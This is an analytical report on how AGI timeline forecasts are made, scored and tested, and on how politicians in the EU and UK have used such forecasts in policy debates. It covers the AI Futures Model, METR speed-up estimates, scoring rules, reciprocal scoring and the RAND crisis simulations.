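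Two assessments from November 2026 disagree about whether AI progress is behind or ahead of the scenario. Naam estimates that the scenario's task lengths, at 80% success, are 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 114 times as long as those in Google's. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is already speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times, which would put events five months ahead of the scenario. They base this on METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and on its guess that AI causes about 80% of the increase.

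This was a serious failure for the AI Futures Model. Less than three months earlier, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive on the team. Either the model was badly wrong or the measurement is too high, and the team mostly chose the first explanation. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, AI's share of the speed-up would be only about 1.2 times, the figure the team used for May in one of its calculations.

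The team got new dates by keeping only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure. These runs gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028. All of these estimates are early, but most draw on the same company's recent acceleration.

The step from there to AGI has less support. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied only AI research. AI that is superhuman at that might still need years to collect data in other fields, which METR's report doesn't address. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the findings as strong evidence that AI research will soon be automated, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Cotra's forecast is now much earlier than her original date of 2050. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research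 right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

### Precise dates from guessed inputs

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's inputs rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The model still produces a specific month and year from them. In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was mid-2032, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085.

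He had also adjusted the model's median by hand, from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. His experience with the *AI 2027* model supports this kind of adjustment. That model had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder, he had said 2030, and he later thought 2030 looked better. But November's revision moved in the opposite direction, so routinely adding a year or two for safety isn't reliable either.

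The date also depends on the modeller. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and use the same code, yet in April 2026 their median forecasts for the automated coder were two years apart. Lifland attributed the largest difference outside the model's explicit inputs to "vibes". FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original model, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected, according to a page saved by Longterm Wiki.

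Few outsiders check this work. A computational physicist wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in their spare time, and describes the model as only about 300 lines of code. Another reader had already run the same code and switched off the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, because it looked suspicious. In *The practical value of flawed models*, that reader admits to missing how odd the curve was, as well as several other problems. A government that relied on a model like this for a large decision should pay a second team to rebuild it from the written description, which would catch bugs and hidden assumptions that reading the code does not.

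These models still have an advantage over a survey median because someone who disagrees can find out exactly where. John Crox replaced a few numbers in Davidson's model and showed why its date was too late, and titotal showed that one assumption largely determined a model's result. Nobody can examine the forecasts of the 2,778 researchers who answered ESPAI in the same way, because their reasons aren't attached to their dates.

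The models also show what would be worth measuring. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he would much rather extrapolate from a series of good studies, repeated every six months, measuring how much AI speeds up programmers, but nobody had produced one. By the simple calculation above, finding out whether that speed-up is closer to a factor of 1.04 or 4 would remove more than two years of uncertainty from his date.

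## Can a long-range forecast be tested before its date?

A long-range forecast can be tested only indirectly before its date. Researchers can test the forecaster, the model behind the forecast, or some of the steps that should come before AGI. These tests mostly assume that what works over a year or two also works over twenty. Even waiting for the date provides limited evidence about the forecast, because AGI can arrive only once.

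### What a single event can show

Suppose Lena gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 10% chance and Omar gives it 50%. If 2030 ends without AGI, the evidence favours Lena by 1.8 to 1, because she gave that outcome a 90% chance and Omar gave it 50%. An official who had trusted them equally and was sure that one of them had the right probability should then be 64% confident that it was Lena. If AGI does arrive by then, the evidence favours Omar by 5 to 1, and the official should be 83% confident that he had the right probability.

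If AGI doesn't arrive, Omar can fairly reply that he gave that outcome a 50% chance. Five independent questions like this one, all going Lena's way, would favour her by about 19 to 1, but the arrival of AGI is a single event. Waiting longer helps a little. If Lena had given AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and Omar 75%, and it still hadn't arrived by then, the official would have waited nine years for evidence that favoured Lena by 3.2 to 1.

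Participants in the XPT estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly, by 0.99 to 0.91.

A single rare event can reverse a ranking of forecasters. In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 34 people to estimate the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average of 11% over 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007.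 The specialists then scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others, although their forecasts and reasons had not changed.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for disasters, because it punishes people more for dismissing something that then happens. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, the Brier scores for forecasts of 1% and 9% will be 0.98 and 0.83, which look similar, while the logarithmic penalties will be 4.6 and 2.4. Logarithmic scoring is better for a question about AGI, but it doesn't provide any more events to score.

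It takes about 100 separate questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* in *Telling the Future*, a newsletter by a participant in the original superforecasting project.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

One way to judge AGI forecasts before their dates is to score forecasters on questions about the near future and trust the most accurate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this with the 38 questions it has scored so far from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It compared each participant's accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risks, including those from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

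This result leaves open whether short-range skill is useful over longer periods. The institute compared accuracy with what people believed about the long term, since nobody knows yet who is right. The accurate forecasters weren't mostly on one side, so their accuracy gave no reason to lean either way. The test was also weak for AI timelines. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and the long-term questions were about catastrophes, so someone could be wrong about how dangerous AGI will be but right about when it will arrive.

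A forecaster who is accurate over one year may not be accurate over twenty. She can do well over one year by assuming that things will carry on roughly as they are, and simple rules of that kind were hard to beat in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over twenty years, she also has to judge which trends will break and what will replace them. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can be well calibrated on precise short-term questions but poorly calibrated on vague long-term ones.

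### Old forecasts from other fields

Other fields have forecasts old enough to check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Depending on how the phrase is read, it could describe a chess computer or no machine that existed in 2000. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the two available sources gave substantially different figures.

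Even the clear forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so a reader can't tell a confident mistake from a cautious one. There was usually no simple forecast, such as an extended trend, to compare them with. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies had checked whether the forecasts were right.

The study by Tetlock and colleagues avoids most of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. All the outcomes were known by 2022.

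A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), measures how well the forecasters distinguished events that happened from those that didn't. A score of 1 means they always gave higher probabilities to the events that happened, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Topic | Forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
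| Borders | Both groups, roughly | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons were almost as accurate when forecasting 25 years ahead as five. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and everyone became less accurate the further ahead they forecast. These results show that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead.

These results are a weak basis for trusting a date for AGI. The nuclear forecasts came from 47 responses, 15 of them from specialists, who spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries changed status. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and describe the result as coming from "easy questions in a placid period of history".

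The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the two topics differed because a country needs known materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check which of them it has, while borders change for all sorts of local reasons. By 1988 several countries had already built nuclear weapons, so the specialists knew what the ingredients were. Forecasting AGI is more like asking a physicist in 1930 when someone would build the first bomb. People who think that enough computing power will produce AGI might disagree, since they can track what they consider the main ingredient.

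### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-range questions, scores forecasts before the outcome is known. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that work separately. Each forecaster wins more money the closer her answer is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to research the question honestly, her best guess at their median should also be her best guess at the truth.

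Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested whether rewarding people for matching a panel of superforecasters produces accurate forecasts, using questions whose answers would be known within weeks. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather on 30 June. They randomly assigned people to compete for prizes for accuracy, compete for prizes for matching the panel, or enter a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. Those who tried to match the panel were about as accurate as those who competed on accuracy, and both groups did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which also scored the ranges people gave, matching the panel worked slightly less well than aiming for accuracy.

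*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that this wasn't quite the two-team method, since the participants were predicting a separate panel. But other research also suggests that agreeing with a crowd is a sign of skill. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) sort the known signs of a good forecaster into five kinds, roughly by strength. Measures of agreement with other forecasters come second, after past accuracy and well ahead of credentials.

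This works because skilled crowds are usually about right on short questions. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains that, for a related method, scores reflect accuracy as long as the organisers can build an unbiased substitute for the truth from people's forecasts. With AGI, a government wants to find out whether the crowd is biased, so it can't assume the forecasts are unbiased.

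Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching the crowd, even when the crowd is wrong. The XPT superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by the time it did. If the organisers had used reciprocal scoring for that question, a forecaster who privately thought the chance was 60% would have earned the most by guessing what the others thought and writing something close to 2.3%. An ordinary accuracy prize would have rewarded her for writing 60%.

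Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example in which three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they agree on any of these numbers, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) cites an earlier scheme of this type in which always giving the same answer brought a higher reward than answering honestly.

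The proposed solution is to include at least one person whom everyone knows to be conscientious, so that the others have to work out what she will say. For this to produce the best answer, everyone must also expect careful researchers to reach the same conclusion, but on AI careful researchers disagree. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the XPT barely moved the specialists or the superforecasters towards each other's views.

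Another difficulty is that someone who knows something the other team doesn't will lose money by using it. Large teams can help, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But the most valuable private information about AGI is probably an AI company's unreleased results, which even a large team can't find by searching.

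The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the XPT participants who best predicted other participants' views gave lower chances of catastrophe from every source. This result is hard to interpret. It may mean that better forecasters see less risk, or only that people with typical views find it easier to guess what everyone else thinks.

Organisers can also use people's judgement to settle a question rather than to score forecasts early, as LEAP does with its panel's vote on AGI. This avoids arguments over definitions, but everyone still has to wait for the result. Readers can also mistake a forecast of votes for a forecast of the event, as LEAP's wording error showed.

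### Milestones and conditional questions

A forecaster can also say what she expects to see on the way to AGI. Suppose she gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance. She thinks AI has a 90% chance of running month-long software projects by 2028 if AGI will arrive by 2035, and a 30% chance if it won't. Her overall probability for the milestone is then 54% (40% of 90% plus 60% of 30%). If AI reaches the milestone, she should raise her forecast for AGI by 2035 to 67%, and if not, she should lower it to 9%.

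Researchers can score the 54% along with her other short-range forecasts, and they can check whether she changes her mind as much as she said she would. They can't check the 90% and the 30%, which connect the milestone to AGI. A sceptic who thinks software projects have little to do with general intelligence might put both at 80%, in which case the milestone's outcome wouldn't change his AGI forecast.

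People who disagree about the long term may still agree about the milestones. A commenter on the institute's announcement quotes the XPT report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI, so those indicators can't show which group is right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe good stand-ins for long-run outcomes as "elusive" and suggest that forecasters should also compete on judging which questions would be most informative.

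Economists have tested a similar method where the long-run results are known. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) used early indicators to predict the eventual effects in nine long-running randomised trials from poorer countries. The predictions were too low on average. According to a forum summary of the paper, the method still made the estimates more precise, with standard errors averaging about half the usual size. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the bias depends on the time between the indicators and the final outcome.

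Those economists could use other data to learn how early indicators relate to later results. Nobody has data on how any indicator relates to AGI, so a milestone test for AI would probably be less reliable than theirs.

Conditional questions are useful for policy, but they are easy to misread. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster might predict more deaths with a mandate, even if she thinks masks save lives, because governments are more likely to order masks in a bad outbreak. Similarly, she might give an earlier date for AGI "if Congress passes a licensing law by 2028", because Congress is more likely to act if AI is advancing quickly. A reader could wrongly conclude that licensing speeds AI up.

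Asking a forecaster to suppose that a law takes effect today, with everything else unchanged, isolates the law's effect. But nobody will ever learn the right answer, because Congress either passes the law today or doesn't, and we can observe only one of those outcomes. When Karger and colleagues used this kind of question to rank pandemic policies, they therefore had to score the forecasters against one another.

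### Running a model on the past

Researchers can test a quantitative model by giving it only the data available in an earlier year, such as 2020, and comparing its output with what happened afterward. Farmer and Lafond used this method on the costs of 53 technologies. It can expose a bad model before the forecast date.

A modeller who already knows the results can easily fit the model to them, even without meaning to. If she tries 20 versions of a worthless model, each with a 5% chance of matching the past few years by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will match. If she publishes only that one, it will appear to have passed a test. Choosing the cases after seeing the results is misleading in a similar way, as when Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that hadn't improved.

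AI timeline models are especially prone to overfitting because they have many adjustable inputs and only a few years of relevant data. Their most important step, estimating how much computing power AGI requires, also can't be tested against the past. A model can correctly reproduce the growth in computing power from 2020 to 2026 and still get that estimate wrong.

Forecasters can solve the fitting problem by freezing a model, publishing it, and scoring it only on what happens afterwards. METR's November 2026 estimate of the AI speed-up provided a test of this kind, and the AI Futures Model did badly. That result was much more informative than a good match with 2025 would have been. The model's developers were right to update it afterwards, but a frozen copy of the old version would be worth keeping so that people can go on scoring it.

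### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently become good at forecasting. AFP reported in October 2026 that they had taken the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate comparison on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question more than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

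An AI forecaster can answer thousands of questions in a day, so it can quickly build a far longer record than any person. It can also repeat a forecast under different assumptions. But its scored forecasts, like people's, are all short-range. Winning a contest that lasts a few months is no better evidence for an AI's forecast about AGI in 2040 than for a person's.

Testing AI forecasters on the past is unreliable because their training data covers the events they would be asked to forecast. If a model in 2026 were told to forecast the next 25 years as if it were 2001, it couldn't reliably disregard its training data about those years. Its answers would look very accurate because they drew on records of what happened.

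A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 2001. Much less of that text is available, and a misdated web page could add later information. The result would also apply to an old-fashioned model, which might forecast quite differently from the latest one. Even so, this is one of the few ways to get thousands of scored 25-year forecasts without waiting 25 years.

For now, an AI's results in forecasting contests are not a reason to give its date for AGI special weight. Its sources also probably include the surveys, *AI 2027* and the Metaculus forecasts, so its answer may partly repeat them.

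### When the forecast changes the outcome

The tests so far have assumed that a forecast has no effect on what it predicts. Moore's law shows how that assumption can fail. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate and predicted that this would continue. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American chip industry then built its technology plans around the prediction. Companies invested enough to keep up because they expected their rivals to do so. Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

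Moore's law was accurate partly because chip companies worked to make it true, so its accuracy doesn't show how much Moore understood about the limits of chips. An AGI forecast could similarly help bring about what it predicts if it attracted money and talented researchers. It could also turn out wrong because it alarmed governments into slowing AI down.

Ordinary scoring rules fail when a forecast changes the chance of the event it predicts. Suppose an influential forecaster can publish either a 20% or a 60% chance of AGI by 2032. If she publishes 20%, investors stay calm and the chance is 20%. If she publishes 60%, they invest heavily and the chance becomes 60%. Either forecast would be correct once published, so calibration can't distinguish between them.

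The Brier score gives the forecaster a reason to publish 20% rather than 60%. Lower scores are better, and her expected score is 0.16 if she publishes 20% and 0.24 if she publishes 60%, because publishing 20% makes the outcome easier to predict. The score is meant to encourage her to report what she believes, but here it rewards her for influencing what happens.

A forecast gets an unfairly bad score if it leads governments to prevent what it predicted. If a forecaster publishes a 60% chance of AGI by 2032, and governments respond with limits that cut the chance to 20%, AGI will probably not arrive by then and she will look like an alarmist. The AI Futures Project now avoids this by giving dates that assume no deliberate slowdown. But if governments do slow AI down, nobody will be able to score those dates. It would help to also publish the probability of a slowdown, which people could score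 whether or not one happens.

Forecasters differ in how much they can influence the outcome they predict. One anonymous answer in a survey of 2,778 researchers won't change what anyone builds, but the head of a company raising billions of dollars can change the outcome. His record on AGI will therefore be the hardest to interpret.

### Tests that could be running now

One way to test a forecast before its date is to check whether the forecaster's probabilities for different dates fit together. If the chance of an event is f each year, the chance that it happens within T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance in the four years to the end of 2030, and expects the yearly chance to stay the same, should give about 47% by the end of 2050. If she says 20%, it is worth asking whether she expects the yearly chance to fall sharply after 2030 or hasn't thought the forecast through.

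Tetlock and colleagues found that most people raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. The nuclear specialists, who were also the most accurate, came closest to the formula. A consistent forecaster can still be wrong, but checking for consistency takes minutes, and any survey that asks about several dates could include it.

Forecasters can also be tested on long-range questions whose answers are due soon. In Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a researcher proposed asking people to forecast the five-to-ten-year results of seven randomised trials. The trials had begun years earlier, so the wait for results would be much shorter. He later reported on Manifund that experienced forecasters did better than academics, although this depended on how he measured accuracy.

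Projects like this could show how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts extend further into the future. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* found that statistical forecasts of long-run trial results became only gradually less reliable over longer periods. Social programmes in trials probably change less abruptly than AI does, so somebody should repeat the exercise with old technologies whose later history the forecasters don't know.

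Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing camps agree on a set of questions, write down the probabilities that each side's view implies, and say in advance how far they will change their minds after each result. People who disagree about AGI could also do this, but they would have to find events on which their forecasts really differ, which was not the case for the XPT's 45 indicators. If one camp gives an event an 80% chance and the other gives it 30%, the result will favour the first camp by 2.7 to 1 if the event happens and the second by 3.5 to 1 if it doesn't. Four or five independent events of that kind would be far more informative than waiting to see whether AGI arrives by 2030.

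The XPT's next large group of questions comes due in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the same people's accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050. The 2030 results will be the first good evidence on whether the participants who did well over two or three years also did well over eight.

Tetlock and colleagues also raise the idea of a new 25-year tournament, from 2024 to 2049. Adding precise questions about AI, including some with shorter deadlines, would take little extra work. The tournament could be worth starting even if waiting until 2049 may sound pointless to someone who expects AGI in 2027. If researchers had started one for AI in 2000, its 25-year results would have come in last year.

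## Are the forecasts reliable enough to justify policy?

AI timeline forecasts are reliable enough to justify preparing for AGI within a few years, but too weak on their own to justify a ban or other costly restrictions. Politicians have already used them to argue for both kinds of policy.

### Timelines in speeches and debates

In a May 2025 speech, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that the EU's next long-term budget should be more flexible (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). The EU had fixed the use of 90% of the current budget in advance. To show how quickly the world was changing, she said that during the last budget negotiations "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

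She named no source for either date, so the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission for its evidence. The answer took about three months, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia.

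More than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw her statement about AI, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) report that the number of signatories later passed 200, and they object that executives who profit from AI are a poor source for public policy.

The critics were right about the sources. The prediction looks better now than it did then, since AI solved hundreds of open mathematics problems in 2026, but "approach human reasoning" is too vague to score. The case for a flexible budget hardly depended on a date. Von der Leyen also said that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, which is a reason for flexibility whether AI matures in 2026 or 2050.

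In early 2026, members of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, gave very different dates within a month. The table draws on Hansard (2026), the official record of debates, for 8 January and 3 February.

| Speaker | Date for superhuman AI | Whose view | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Fairfax, 8 January | "Possibly as early as 2030" | Not stated | A ban on developing superintelligence |
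| Lord Leong, for the government, 3 February | By 2030 | "Some experts" | To continue current policy |
| Baroness Berger, 3 February | "The next couple of years" | Lord Leong's, as she understood him | New regulation and independent testing |
| Lord Ranger, 3 February | 2040 to 2045, "if at all" | "Most experts" | More government contracts for small AI companies |

None of them named a survey or a model. Lord Leong had said only that some experts believed AI "could" exceed human capabilities by 2030. Baroness Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected within a couple of years, and he didn't correct her. When Lord Markham asked whether the government was preparing its own forecast, Lord Leong replied with figures on AI spending.

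Lord Fairfax's proposal depends much more on its forecast date than von der Leyen's does. He feared there might be "only, say, five years" left to act. If superintelligence were fifty years away, there would be little reason to ban it now.

The British government rejected a moratorium later in January, arguing that the best protection against AI's harms was for Britain to lead in developing and using it (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September the government declined to support a bill to ban superintelligence but left room for narrower measures on national security.

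Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports that by 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". People can check this claim about recent progress more easily than a predicted date.

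The Canadian government's Privy Council Office helped run an exercise on AI and national security in spring 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends that governments act immediately, partly because of "potential short timelines". This uses the forecasts more carefully, because the argument only requires short timelines to be possible, not likely.

### RAND's exercises

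A simulation by RAND researchers gives some idea of how officials might respond to a claimed date in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the simulation, in which participants had to recommend a course of action to the US president. They first read intelligence reports that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for the government's support.

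Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

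All six runs used one scenario, and Predd and colleagues don't report assigning definitions at random. Some participants may have settled on a response first and then chosen a definition of AGI that made it seem urgent. Still, the exercise points to a real danger that a short timeline will lead a government to skip the checks that might have shown the timeline was wrong. The participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

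### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail against basing policy on a related kind of forecast, the probability that AI will cause human extinction rather than the date of AGI. They start from the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, if a government restricts the open release of AI models because of a forecast, it must be able to justify that forecast to the people who lose out.

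Forecasters can justify a probability by counting past cases or by relying on a theory. Car insurers can count accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past extinctions similar to one caused by AI. Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI.

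The remaining basis for these forecasts is personal judgement, which critics call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least a hundred times smaller.

A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. For a one-in-a-million danger, her forecast is 10,000 times too high. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 1% of her forecasts are affected, and each one barely worsens her accuracy score.

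If ε is the lowest probability she ever gives, she loses about ε² per forecast on average under logarithmic scoring and about ε³ under Brier scoring. Luck makes scores vary far more than that. To tell the two forecasters apart, the number of forecasts needed is therefore roughly

1/ε⁴ with the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score

When ε is 1%, that is a hundred million or a trillion forecasts. Nobody will ever have a record that long, so nobody could tell from her scores that she exaggerates rare dangers.

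### How much of this applies to dates

The objection about theory applies almost fully to timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise attempts to estimate how much computation AGI needs from how much the human brain uses, which is how Cotra's 2020 model produced its dates.

No one has built AGI, but the lack of past cases is less of a problem for timelines because past trends can support a forecast of an AI milestone a year or two ahead. They cannot support a forecast of AGI itself.

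Forecasting skill is also partly testable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well in the past will probably predict the next ones well too, but they object that the milestones often mean too little. For example, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus had given a combined probability of 96% that AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that forecast because the question is really about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They say that if they thought it was about AGI, they would support making a safe transition to AGI a global priority.

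The problem with rare events shrinks quickly as the probabilities rise. By the same formula, using the logarithmic score, it would take about 10,000 forecasts to detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below 10%, and about 600 to detect one who never goes below 20%. Few people have made even 600 scored forecasts about AI, though it is possible. A claim that AGI has a 1% chance of arriving next year is still as hard to check as a claim about extinction.

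Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of the risk are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it or make forecasts about it. The same selection bias could make predicted dates for AGI too early, although most short-range forecasts of AI test scores have been too low.

Whether the principle about liberty applies depends on what a government wants to do with the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecast needn't satisfy every reasonable person if the stakes are lower, as when a government prepares for economic disruption. By that standard, a disputed timeline could help justify a retraining programme but not a ban on open models.

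The principle would go too far as a strict rule. Reasonable people disagree about forecasts early in a pandemic, but governments sometimes have to close schools. It also covers only freedom that the state takes away. If someone uses an open model to make a pathogen, the victims lose much more than a company does when it has to keep a model private. The principle works better as a requirement that more restrictive policies have stronger evidence.

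One reader of the essay pointed out that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. They promise to argue for this elsewhere, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could be confident about what would increase it.

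### Waiting is also a bet

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. A government that puts off a decision until the forecasts improve is also relying on a timeline, because it assumes the decision can wait that long.

Sarma and colleagues give the example of help for people who lose their jobs to AI. Governments need years to pass the laws and build the systems for better unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. If that takes five years, a government that waits for mass layoffs before it starts is betting that the layoffs will build up slowly. That may be a good bet, but ministers should have to defend it, just as they would have to defend spending the money now.

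Governments also prepare for wars without agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues point out that American planners don't wait for a consensus on the probability of a crisis over Taiwan before drawing up a response. Chorev and Predd add in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) that leaders rarely get to choose their crises. George W. Bush, for example, planned to reduce America's commitments abroad before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

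This comparison supports planning much more than it supports restrictions, because a plan for a war over Taiwan doesn't restrict what anyone does today. Planners also have some idea of what wars and pandemics look like because both have happened many times, while nobody has that kind of experience with AGI.

Clear evidence may also come too late. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) expects that it will, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that Bengio chairs, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

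In practice, governments may wait for a disaster before acting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that more than 70% of the foreign policy experts it surveyed thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. These answers are also forecasts, and the respondents were not mainly AI specialists, but they know how governments behave.

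Rules can work even when they are made before a technology needs them. In a Lords debate on 29 January 2026, recorded in Hansard, Lord Hunt gave the example of Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The limit therefore did not restrict research at first. A ban on developing superintelligence would cost more, because companies are already spending heavily to build it.

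### The costs of acting too early or too late

A common argument is that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments might then regulate in a panic. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that started in the 2020s will have paid early for experts and testing facilities. Sarma and colleagues think both would be useful anyway.

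The argument is much weaker for regulation. Large companies can afford the lawyers and paperwork that new rules require, while start-ups often can't. Limits on open models could leave a few companies in control of the technology. Badly written rules could also stop people from using AI for defence, such as finding security flaws before criminals do. These harms are much less visible than a disaster. Sarma and colleagues note that they are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

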